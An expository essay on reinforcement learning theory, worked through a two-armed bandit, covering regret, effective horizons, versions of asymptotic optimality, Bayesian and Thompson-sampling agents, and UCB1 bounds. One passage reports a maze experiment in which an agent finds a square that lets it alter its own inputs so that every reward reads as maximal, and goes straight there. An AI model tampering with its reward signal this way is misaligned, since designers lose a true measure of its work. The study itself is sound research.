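# Short-run performance of limited agents and guarantees of optimality in the limit

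## Agents, horizons and regret

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. The agent starts out ignorant of its environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and has to work out from those rewards what to do. Much of the theory consists of guarantees, which are proofs that an agent of some design will come to act as well as possible in every environment of some class. The most general guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite time, and they usually assume unlimited computation. Real agents are limited agents, with finite computation, memory and data, and their users judge them on a finite run, such as a single game or a week's work. How much one can infer about the finite run from a guarantee about the limit depends on a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated with one very small example.

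### The loop, and the value of a policy

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from the history, and it may involve chance. The environment is the corresponding rule that produces the next observation and reward from the history and the agent's action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data, and whose observations are camera and sensor readings. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

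The small example is a bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent faces two machines. Machine A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.4; otherwise they pay nothing. The agent does not know these rates. It observes only the payouts, and its pulls do not change either machine. It still faces a tradeoff, because each pull of B to learn more about it earns 0.1 less, on average, than a pull of A.

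How good is a policy? The obvious measure is the total reward it can expect, but over endless time that total is infinite for a policy that always pulls A and equally infinite for one that always pulls B. Discounting gets round this. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps from now counts for γᵏ of its face value. At γ = 0.99, always pulling A is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and always pulling B is worth 40. It is convenient to multiply by 1 − γ, as Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, do, so that values lie on the same scale as single rewards:

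value = (1 − γ) × expected sum of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The two policies are worth 0.5 and 0.4 on this scale, which applies from here on. An optimal policy has the highest possible value after every history. Someone who knew the rates would always pull A.

### Larger environments

Most of the literature uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the canonical framework of the field. In an MDP, the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, and a board game played against a fixed opponent is an MDP with a great many states. A robot that has to remember what lies behind a closed door is outside the framework, at least if the "state" is what its camera shows. The more general theory therefore lets the environment depend on the whole history.

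An agent that does not know its environment can use a Bayesian mixture, a weighted average of candidate environments with weights that change as evidence comes in. Suppose an agent considers just two candidates, the true bandit and its mirror image in which B is the better machine, and starts with equal weights. It pulls A once and A pays. That outcome has probability 0.5 under the true candidate and 0.4 under the mirror image, so the weight on the truth rises only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

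AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the extreme case of this idea. Its list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on those with shorter programs, and it takes the action that maximizes expected reward under the resulting mixture. No computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the "big crux" and adds that the measure of intelligence based on AIXI is also uncomputable. AIXI is an ideal for comparison with agents that people can build.

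Large classes of environments also contain traps, which are situations with low reward from which the agent cannot recover, whatever it does later. The bandit has no traps, since a bad choice loses reward only on that pull.

### The effective horizon

Discounting gives less weight to later rewards. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining discounted reward is below a chosen tolerance.

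The calculation is short. After k steps, the steps still to come carry a share γᵏ of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, the effective horizon is the smallest k for which 0.99ᵏ is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms,

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07,

so the effective horizon is 299 steps. (After 298 steps the remaining share is 0.05004, just too much; after 299 it is 0.0495.)

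Two policies that agree for the next 299 steps can differ in value by at most 0.05, whatever they do afterwards. Leike proves the corresponding bound for discounting in general. In the bandit, always pulling A is worth 0.5, and pulling A for 299 steps and then the worse arm, B, forever is worth only slightly less, 0.495.

The horizon depends much more on the discount factor than on the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 lengthens the horizon to only 459 steps. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 instead lengthens it to 2,995.

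*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses "effective horizon" for a different quantity, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. That is a sensible measure of time scale (rewards lose half their weight after about 69 steps), but about 37 percent of the total weight still remains after 100 steps. Here the term means the 299-step horizon, with its stated tolerance.

With a fixed discount factor, an agent's horizon stays the same length, while other discounting schemes let it grow as the agent ages. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue for allowing a growing horizon, on the grounds that humans also generally become less myopic as they grow older. They show that the choice of discounting scheme affects which guarantees are possible.

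### Regret

Unlike value, which measures expected reward from the present onward, regret measures the reward an agent lost over a run. The regret of a policy after m steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for those m steps, minus the expected total reward of the agent's own policy. Neither total is discounted.

In the bandit the best policy always pulls A, so regret is 0.1 times the expected number of times the agent has pulled B. An agent that always pulls B has regret 0.1m, and one that chooses between A and B by coin toss each time has regret 0.05m. Both grow linearly with m.

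Theorists look for regret that is sublinear, which means that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, m. This is the same as requiring the average loss per step, which is regret divided by m, to go to zero as m grows. The total loss can still keep growing. If an agent's regret equals the square root of m, for example, it has lost 100 in total after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. After a million steps it has lost 1,000, or 0.001 per step. For anyone who bears the total loss, the falling average may be less reassuring than it sounds.

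Even sublinear regret cannot be guaranteed in general, because some environments contain traps. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's in which the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 at every step forever ("heaven") or to a reward of 0 at every step forever ("hell"). In a second environment, the two actions swap places. The agent cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in, so whichever action it takes, its regret after m steps is m in one of them. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both. A guarantee of sublinear regret therefore requires the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

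### What "optimal in the limit" means

Put in words, an agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its shortfall in value goes to zero as time goes to infinity. The shortfall at any moment is the gap between the best value available from where the agent now stands and the value its own policy will get from there. (There are several versions, which differ in how they treat chance and occasional lapses.)

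This definition is weak mainly for two reasons. First, the shortfall may take any amount of time to shrink, and a different amount in each environment. Second, the shortfall is measured from the agent's current situation, so past losses don't count, even if they have permanently lowered the best available value. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walked into an inescapable hell would count as optimal from then on, since no policy does better than any other there. Optimality is defined this way because nobody can guarantee bounded regret where there are many traps, but, as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) argues, one can still demand that a learner make the best of whatever situation it is in.

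If the bandit had a third option, sitting out the round for a reward of 0, an agent could sit out the first billion rounds and then pull A every time. At one round per second, it would do nothing for almost 32 years.

This agent is asymptotically optimal because its shortfall in value is exactly zero from round one billion and one onwards, and the limit does not depend on earlier rounds. It also passes the regret test. It loses an expected 500 million in reward during the idle rounds, but its regret stays at 500 million from then on, so regret divided by the number of rounds m goes to zero. After two billion rounds the average loss is still 0.25 per round, half of what the best policy earns. After a trillion rounds it is 0.0005.

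It matters that nothing in the bandit is irreversible. If the machines shut down for good unless the idle agent pulled one in the first thousand rounds, its regret would grow linearly. The idle agent would still count as asymptotically optimal, for the same reason as the agent in hell.

Leike concludes that under such optimality notions any finite number of steps is irrelevant and an agent can be "arbitrarily lazy". He also notes that this fits poorly with discounting. At γ = 0.99, all but a twentieth of the value lies in the next 299 steps. The idle agent's value at the outset, under its own discounted objective, is 0.5 × 0.99^1,000,000,000, which is zero to more than four million decimal places. The agent passes even though it could hardly do worse. The theorems are still true, and they are useful because an agent that fails in the limit has a flaw that no amount of experience will fix.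 But an agent can pass however it performs over any run that a person could watch.

The value test and the regret test also differ slightly. In an adaptation of another of Leike's examples, an agent pulls B on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and A on all other rounds. In a million rounds it pulls B 20 times and has a regret of 2, which is very low. But on each of those rounds the agent's value (at γ = 0.99) is at least 0.001 below the optimum, and because such rounds keep occurring, the shortfall does not converge to zero. This agent is far better than the idle one by any practical standard, but the strict version of the limit test ranks the idle one higher.

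### Three sources of shortfall

An agent can do worse than the best policy for quite different reasons, and it is easy to blame the wrong one.

A limited agent may have too little data. After ten pulls of each machine, B, the worse one, has the better record about a quarter of the time; after a hundred pulls of each, it still does about 7 percent of the time. More thought would not help an agent in that position, because its evidence favors the wrong machine. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, shows the effect in a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid, in which only one square gives rewards. He ran an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which means that it draws one candidate environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that candidate were true, and then draws again. The agent did not find the reward square within the first 50 steps in any of 50 runs. Yet Leike,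 Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that a policy of this type is optimal in the limit, in one of the weaker senses.

An agent may also have too little computation, in which case it can know the environment perfectly and still act badly, as a chess player can know all the rules and lose. Aslanides tested this case too, with an agent that had the true model of the maze and only had to plan a route by simulating possible futures. When he allowed it very few simulations per move, it never found the rewarding square. More experience would not have helped, because the agent had nothing left to learn about the maze.

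The third possibility is that the agent is pursuing the wrong objective. Suppose the bandit has an extra machine, available only in the first round, which pays 1 in each of the next hundred rounds and then shuts down every machine. At γ = 0.99 this is worth 0.63, against 0.5 for pulling A forever, so the optimal discounted policy takes it. Over 10,000 rounds that policy collects 100, where pulling A would have collected about 5,000. The policy is optimal for the discounted objective its designer chose, but the designer then judged it on total reward. Leike and colleagues note that, where recovery is impossible, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret for this reason. The mismatch can also lie in the reward itself. In another of Aslanides's mazes, one square lets the agent alter its own inputs so that every reward reads as the maximum. Once that square came within its planning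 horizon of six steps, the agent stopped searching for the real payout and went straight there.

The limit theorems deal almost entirely with the shortage of data. They allow unlimited experience, and they mostly assume that the agent can compute whatever its policy requires and that the reward measures what its designers care about. An agent with too little computation or the wrong objective can therefore keep falling short however long it runs.

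## Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Loose definitions of asymptotic optimality do not specify what happens in unlucky runs, or whether an agent may keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare. Theorists have proposed several definitions that settle both points. In very general classes of environments, an agent can meet some of these definitions but provably cannot meet others.

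### Four versions of the definition

Let dₜ be the agent's shortfall in value at step t. Leike distinguishes four requirements, each of which must hold in every environment of the class.

| Asymptotic optimality | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | dₜ → 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | E[dₜ] → 0 |
| In probability | P(dₜ > ε) → 0 for every ε > 0 |
| Weak | (d₁ + … + dₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1 |

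Since dₜ lies between 0 and 1, optimality in mean and in probability are equivalent. Strong optimality implies all the others. Weak optimality and optimality in mean do not imply each other.

The earlier bandit agent, which pulls the worse machine, B, on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, fails the strong version but is weakly optimal. Each pull of B adds at most 0.1 to the total shortfall, so after a million rounds the average shortfall is about two millionths.

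If the agent pulls B at random, with probability 1/t on round t, then with probability 1 it never stops pulling B (it does so about 14 times in the first million rounds), but it is still strongly optimal. Value is an expectation over everything still undecided, including the agent's own coin tosses, so the shortfall before round t is at most 0.1/t. A random lapse counts beforehand only in proportion to its probability, whereas a scheduled lapse counts in full.

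### Why exploration can never end

Lattimore and Hutter build their proofs on an environment with two buttons. Pressing "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives nothing, so the best policy is to press up forever. A variant is identical until some time T. After T, an unbroken run of down presses unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press of down, once the run has lasted through a quarter of the discounted weight. At a discount factor of 0.99 this takes 29 presses, with the first 28 earning nothing and each one from the 29th onward earning 1. Pressing down is then worth 0.99²⁸, or 0.755, compared with 0.5 for pressing up.

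An agent that presses down ten times and gives up learns nothing about this lock, because only a complete run tests it. In general, exploration has to last for a whole effective horizon, because a prize within that distance can be large enough to matter. The agent also has to repeat this exploration infinitely often, because there is a separate candidate environment for every date T at which the lock might start working, and a run at step 1,000 cannot rule out a lock that starts working at step 2,000.

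No deterministic agent can do this and still be strongly optimal. Suppose the lock does not exist and a deterministic agent keeps making runs of 29 down presses. At the start of each run its value is at most 0.5 × 0.99²⁹, or 0.374, because it is certain to complete the run. Its shortfall therefore keeps returning to at least 0.126, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making runs. Now consider an environment where the lock starts working only after the last run. The agent never tries the lock again, so its history is exactly the same as in the environment without a lock, and it collects at most 0.5 where 0.755 is available. The proof covers the class of all deterministic computable environments, with any computable discount function.

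The argument works only if there are infinitely many candidate dates. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step in any finite class of environments.

Lattimore and Hutter's other negative results concern weak optimality. If a deterministic policy is computable, an environment can run a copy of it and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy is about to take. The agent always receives 0 and the best policy always receives 1, so the average shortfall is 1. No computable deterministic policy is therefore even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, and a small change to the construction rules out strong optimality for computable randomized policies too. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the environment has to be about as complex as the agent and designed around it, and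 most of the world is not like that. Lattimore and Hutter do worry about environments that contain other learning agents, where the two sides might keep becoming more complex than each other. They also concede that in practice people usually care about more immediate behavior than behavior in the limit.

Patience can also rule out weak optimality. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at any step t half of the remaining weight lies more than t steps ahead. Exploring for a whole horizon therefore takes the agent about as long as it has already been running, and its average performance never recovers. With this discounting, no deterministic agent is weakly optimal, whether or not it is computable.

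With a fixed discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it also starts a burst of log n actions chosen by coin toss. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, while the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

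Suppose that the lock exists and that the lockless environment comes earlier on the list. The agent will then press up until a burst happens to contain 29 down presses in a row, a run that takes a fair coin about a billion tosses on average. By step n the agent has made about (ln n)²/2 exploratory moves, so as a rough estimate, it reaches a billion when n has about 20,000 digits.

### Bayesian agents stop exploring too soon

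Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and Leike gives a version of the proof that covers every Bayes-optimal agent, meaning one that maximizes expected reward under a fixed mixture of environments.

The proof uses an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other action leads into a corridor without rewards, which is so long that an agent entering it at step t has a value of at most 1/t. Suppose this environment is the true one, and let w be the weight that the agent's mixture initially gives it. Because the environment is deterministic, observations never lower its weight below w, so the agent's estimate of the best value it can get is always at least w/2.

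As a Bayesian agent follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. If the agent entered the corridor infinitely often, its estimates at those moments would have to fall toward zero along with 1/t. But they never fall below w/2, so there is a last visit to the corridor. In an environment that behaves the same way until then but afterward pays 1 for the exploratory action, the agent gets 0.5 when 1 is available, and this gap remains at every later step.

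Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent has unlimited computation and reasons without error, but it stops exploring because it estimates that exploring further would reduce its expected reward. More time does not help, since the agent no longer gathers the evidence that would change its estimates. Leike points out that the same agent would learn to act optimally from a history in which some other policy had explored enough. One remedy is therefore to add exploration to the Bayesian agent. Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn enough by doing so. It is weakly optimal as long as its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

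### Exploring at random, with and without commitment

Thompson sampling acts on one randomly drawn candidate environment at a time. In the version that Leike and colleagues analyze, the agent follows the optimal policy for the drawn environment for an effective horizon, then draws again. The tolerance that defines this horizon shrinks toward zero over time. They proved that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean under any discounting scheme and in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, even if the environments involve chance.

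The intuition comes from comparing the reward each candidate environment predicts with the reward the agent can earn in the true one. Some candidates have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent acts on one of these, it earns less than predicted, and the candidate loses weight. Candidates that predict too little reward are harder to rule out. The true environment may behave exactly as such a candidate predicts while the agent follows that candidate's optimal policy, so the agent learns nothing. But the weight on the true environment does not vanish, so the agent keeps drawing good candidates from time to time. It then earns more than the pessimistic candidates predicted was possible, and they lose weight too. For deterministic environments, this argument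 is close to a proof. In stochastic environments, a run of low rewards may just be bad luck, and Leike's proof uses heavier statistical tools.

The Bayes-optimal agent tries the lock only if it expects to gain more than it gives up. The Thompson sampler tries it about as often as its weights make the lock probable, however much reward that gives up. This keeps it learning, but it can lose a lot of reward. In an example adapted from Leike, with numbers added, a bandit has 1,001 arms. The first always gives a reward of 0.995. Exactly one of the other thousand gives 1, the rest give nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm and loses 5 over a thousand rounds, compared with always pulling the best arm. A Thompson sampler that moves to a new arm after each failure tries about 500 arms before it finds the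 best one, and loses about 500. It then loses nothing more, while the Bayesian agent keeps losing 0.005 per round, so their total losses are equal after about 100,000 rounds. Only the Thompson sampler is asymptotically optimal here, but the Bayesian agent gets more reward on average over the first thousand rounds.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to the candidate it has drawn. Leike shows this with a two-step detour that may or may not end in a prize. If there is no prize, an agent that knew this would turn back after the first step. A Thompson sampler that has drawn a candidate with a prize carries on, and its shortfall is then at least (γ − γ²)/2, or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. With probability 1, this happens infinitely often.

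*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, removes the commitment with an agent called Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Most of the time Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. It also considers "expeditions" of every length m, each the m-step plan from which it expects to learn the most. It measures learning by how far the weights on its candidate environments would move. At every step, the probability of taking the action that a given m-step expedition prescribes is the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expected information gain.

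To finish an m-step expedition, Inq has to decide in its favor m separate times. The paper acknowledges that this seems inefficient, and it is. For a ten-step expedition the cap is 1/1,100 per step, so the chance of completing it by that route alone is at most about 1 in 10³⁰. But if an agent locked itself into long expeditions, its value would drop sharply infinitely often, as the Thompson sampler's does on a small scale. Inq's starting weights also have finite entropy, so the total information it can gain in expectation is finite. Its probability of exploring therefore falls to zero, but only as the information left to gain from expeditions runs out.

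Inq achieves strong optimality in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. The proof requires a bounded horizon, which a fixed discount factor provides, and the paper conjectures that no agent whose horizon grows without bound can match this result. Inq is uncomputable over the full class, so the experiments used an approximation that planned six steps ahead in simulated mazes. On a 10-by-10 grid it performed about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp. On a 20-by-20 grid it did better than Thompson sampling, which moved at random whenever it drew a candidate environment whose reward lay beyond its planning horizon.

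### Optimality without a model of the environment

All of these agents keep an explicit list of possible environments. Most practical reinforcement learning agents keep no such list and learn directly which actions lead to high reward. Kim and Lee proved the first optimality theorem for an agent of this kind in general environments. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), uses its history to predict, for each available action, the discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action now and then behaves as usual. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a small fixed probability it picks one at random.

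Because that probability never shrinks, AIQI's shortfall does not go to zero. Kim and Lee prove instead that for any ε > 0 there are settings with which, with probability 1, the limit superior of the shortfall is at most ε. That is, it eventually stays below any level higher than ε. For ε = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, their sufficient conditions let AIQI act at random at most once in 20,000 steps. It has to predict rewards over 986 steps, sorted into at least 20,000 levels. (They also ran a computable approximation.)

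The theorem gives no time by which its guarantee takes effect, and the proof suggests that it may take very long. With two actions and these settings, the proof applies once the probabilities that AIQI's predictor assigns to future events are all within about 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ of the true ones. The agent may well perform acceptably long before that, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Another condition, called a grain of truth, is that the candidates AIQI's predictor averages over must include the correct one. This is circular for AIQI because its future rewards depend on its later actions, which depend on its predictions, so the correct candidate has to describe a world that contains the predictor itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, treat the same condition as a central difficulty for agents that predict one another. Like Kim and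 Lee, they satisfy it with reflective oracles, which are idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. The oracles answer at random where any definite answer would contradict itself.

If another policy generated the history, AIQI learns how good each action is when that policy chooses the actions that follow, and those choices may not be optimal. AIXI lacks this weakness and learns to act optimally from such a history whenever any agent could.

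### No rate and no general regret bound

None of these theorems bounds the time an agent needs. For Markov decision processes, theorists can often prove that an agent comes within ε of optimal, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps that grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Leike notes that no such bound is possible in general environments. The lock shows why, since T can be any date. All the versions of optimality in the table are also tail events, meaning that no finite stretch of time affects whether they hold, so the agent that idles for a billion rounds satisfies them all.

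Regret does count the early losses, but the example of heaven and hell already rules out a general guarantee of sublinear regret. Leike shows what it takes to get one back. He calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has followed even the worst policy for t steps can then switch to the best one and lose almost nothing compared with having followed the best one throughout:

sup over π of |E[V*ₜ after following the optimal policy] − E[V*ₜ after following π]| → 0 as t → ∞,

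where V*ₜ is the best value available at step t. In a recoverable environment, and with reasonably regular discounting, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret.

Whether an environment counts as recoverable depends on the discounting. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, a mistake that takes ten unrewarded steps to undo can lose the agent almost 10 percent of the available value, whether it happens at step 100 or step one million. The environment then counts as recoverable only if recovery gets ever faster as the agent ages, which is true of few environments. If the horizon grows, the same ten steps matter less and less. Under one scheme that Leike recommends, in which step t has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the loss is up to about 5 percent at step 10,000 and 0.5 percent at step one million. However, Inq's proof excludes growing horizons. Thompson sampling has a weaker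 guarantee, but it holds under any discounting, so it implies sublinear regret in many more environments, though with no bound on how fast the average regret falls.

### Trying everything, including what is fatal

Limit theorems require exploration, which becomes a serious problem when some mistakes are permanent. Suppose that pressing down 29 times unlocks a reward of 1 in one candidate environment and destroys the agent in another. The two histories are identical until the 29th press. The agent must try all 29 presses to be asymptotically optimal in a class that contains the first environment, but doing so destroys it if it is in the second.

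*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Cohen and colleagues that an agent which becomes asymptotically optimal in general environments must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, even those from which it cannot recover. Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent leaves exploration to trusted mentors. Leike, who credits the formulation to the philosopher Toby Ord, writes that the agent either falls into a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

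Failing the test of optimality in the limit may well be better for the people who have to live with the agent. The Bayesian agent in Orseau's proof settles for a reward of 0.5 when 1 is available, but it stops pressing unknown buttons. This caution isn't reliable, because whether a Bayesian agent avoids traps or heads straight for them depends on the weights it starts with.

### How much depends on the prior

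Bayes-optimality is attractive for studying short runs because the agent maximizes expected reward under its mixture from the first action. The difficulty is the prior, the initial weighting of the candidates. Leike proves that for any finite horizon and any deterministic policy, some prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment makes that policy the only optimal one.

His construction works on the original bandit. It starts with a bad habit, such as always pulling B. An ordinary mixture of environments gets 10 percent of the weight, and altered copies of the same environments get the other 90 percent. In the copies, everything is normal as long as the agent pulls B, but the first pull of anything else leads to zero reward forever. Pulling B is worth about 0.4, while any other pull is worth at most 0.1 because it has a 90 percent chance of ending all reward. So the agent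 pulls B. The ordinary environments and the altered copies predict the same results from pulling B, so no observation changes their relative weights, and the agent pulls B on every later round.

Leike calls this a dogmatic prior. With an infinite horizon, the agent is guaranteed to keep its habit only as long as the habit's expected reward stays above a fixed level, here 0.1. With a finite horizon there are only finitely many possible histories, so one can set the level below anything the habit might earn, and the agent never abandons the habit. Leike also constructs a prior under which every policy is optimal for the first m steps. In effect, a hidden random key scrambles the meaning of each of those actions, so no action looks better than any other.

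Nobody would deliberately choose such contrived priors, but they show that we can't infer anything about an agent's actual rewards from its being Bayes-optimal over a finite run unless we also know something about its prior. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. He found no way to single out the natural priors. Requiring a prior to be simple relative to some reference computer doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of computer is also arbitrary.

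### Why prediction is easier than action

Dogmatic priors no longer control an agent's behavior if the agent looks only one step ahead and its task is to predict a sequence, with a reward for each correct guess, because such an agent gives no weight to threatened future losses. The guarantee available in this setting is much stronger than any available for action.

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits with a weighted mixture of all programs that could generate it, where each additional bit of program length halves the weight. If the shortest program that generates the sequence is K bits long, it makes at most K wrong predictions over all time.

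In a simplified version of the argument, the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates the programs that made the wrong prediction, which held at least half of the remaining weight. After k mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The correct program starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ and is never eliminated, so k cannot exceed K. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, even over a trillion steps.

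Choosing a different programming language changes this bound only by a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. Leike's bad priors show that nothing similar is possible for AIXI. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guesses, but an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took, so an error about an action it never takes can last forever.

The bound can be uninformative over short runs. If the sequence stops after 80 bits and its shortest program is 100 bits long, the bound permits an error on every bit. The bound also does not determine when the errors occur. A sequence of a billion zeros followed by ones has a short program, but a predictor that has made no errors for most of that time will still be wrong when the ones begin.

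### Confidence about the near and the distant future

The same reasoning applies to an agent or observer that has seen only good results and is predicting how long they will last. Ebtekar and Cohen report a 2020 observation by Cohen and Hutter that, for an agent with a Solomonoff prior, confidence that all future rewards will be acceptable can grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent typically becomes confident about the near future much earlier.

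The growth is slow because very large numbers can have very short descriptions. In some environments, all goes well until a certain step and then everything fails. A short program can specify a failure at step 10¹⁰⁰, so the corresponding environment might have a weight of one in a million. No amount of good experience before that step is evidence against it, so the agent's doubt about the whole future would stay above one in a million for 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

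Faster-growing functions make this worse. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a program can specify the date f(n) with a fixed piece of code for f plus a description of n, which takes slightly more than log₂ n bits. The weight on failure at that date is then roughly proportional to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the doubt is still of that order just before step f(n).

Doubt about the next step behaves differently, because each possible failure date contributes to it only once. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/2 to "never fails" and spreads the other half over all possible dates. As long as nothing has gone wrong, the probabilities it assigns to failure at the next step, added up over all time, come to at most 1, so it can consider immediate failure more than 1 percent likely at no more than 100 steps. For failure within the next h steps, the sum is at most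 h. An agent with an effective horizon of 299 steps therefore puts the chance of failure within that horizon above 1 percent at no more than 29,900 steps ever. Those steps can come late, clustered just before any date that is simple to describe, however distant.

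## Regret bounds that hold at every finite time

The agent that sits out the first billion rounds of the bandit meets every criterion for optimality in the limit, although it gives up an expected 500 million in reward. A regret bound that holds at every finite time rules out such an agent. With the same three options (machine A, machine B and sitting out), a simple rule called UCB1 has an expected regret of less than 2,000 after a billion rounds. Theorists can prove such bounds only for much narrower classes of environments than the limit theorems cover.

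### What a finite-time bound assumes

An agent has to try an option before it can rule it out, so any worst-case bound grows with the number of options. An MDP with S states and A actions has S × A state-action pairs, and even the best possible worst-case bounds are vacuous until the number of episodes exceeds roughly S × A. This is manageable for a robot on a grid of 100 squares. But if the state is a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) states, and the bounds are vacuous for any run that could ever take place.

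The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes, as it always can in a bandit. In episodic problems, a reset returns the agent to a starting state after a fixed number of steps, so a bad choice can reduce reward only for the rest of that episode. Without resets, theorists usually assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) note in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that sublinear regret in this setting requires some structural assumption of this sort.

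A finite-time regret bound can hold even when rewards change. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, let an adversary choose new losses before every episode, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, their algorithm still has regret of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. This regret is measured against the best single policy in hindsight, which may itself do poorly against such an adversary.

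### The upper-confidence-bound rule

*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced UCB1. This rule scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and pulls the machine with the highest score.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n pulls lies at least c above the true rate is at most e^(−2nc²), and the same holds for lying at least c below it. UCB1 allows an error probability of t⁻⁴ at step t. Setting 2nc² equal to 4 ln t gives

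score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n).

Suppose that after 1,000 pulls, A has given a reward on 450 of 900 pulls and B on 40 of 100. The bonuses are 0.124 for A and 0.372 for B, so the scores are 0.624 and 0.772. UCB1 pulls B, despite A's better record, because 100 pulls are too few to rule out that B is the better arm. Each pull of B shrinks its bonus. While UCB1 pulls A instead, the slow growth of ln t raises B's bonus again, so UCB1 never stops testing B, but tests it less and less often.

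The proof asks what has to go wrong for UCB1 to pull B. Let Δ be the gap between the two rates, here 0.1. If A's score is at least its true rate of 0.5, B's average is at most one bonus above its true rate of 0.4, and B's bonus is at most Δ/2, then B's score cannot exceed A's. So whenever UCB1 pulls B (ignoring ties), at least one of these conditions has failed. The first two fail only through bad luck. For any given numbers of pulls, each does so with probability at most t⁻⁴, and even added up over all possible numbers of pulls and over all time, these failures account for at most π²/3 pulls of B, or about 3.3. The third condition fails only until the agent has pulled B 8 ln t / Δ² times. Since each pull of B costs Δ, the expected regret after any number of steps T is at most

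8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ.

With more than two machines, the bound has one such pair of terms for each inferior machine. It holds at every T and requires neither a prior nor knowledge of the gap.

### When the bound starts to say something

With a gap of 0.1, the bound is 80 ln T + 0.43. After 1,000 steps the bound is 553, but an agent that pulled B every time would have lost only 100. The bound falls below 0.1T, the most any agent can lose, only after about 7,100 steps. It guarantees a better result than choosing by coin toss only after about 15,400 steps. After a million steps, the bound on total regret is about 1,106, or 0.0011 per step.

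UCB1 does much better than this bound. If the averages stayed exactly at the true rates, the rule would keep the two scores roughly equal, so we can estimate the number of pulls by setting the scores equal. By this estimate, UCB1 pulls B about 250 times in the first 1,000 steps and loses 25, half of what a coin-tosser loses. After 7,100 steps it has lost about 76, while the bound is 710. Several simplifications in the proof make the bound looser. For instance, the proof requires the bonus to fall to half the gap, when a bonus of nearly the whole gap would often be enough.

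A smaller gap keeps the bound vacuous for longer. At a gap of 0.01, it is vacuous for the first 1.1 million steps, although the agent also has less to lose per step.

### How much better any rule could do

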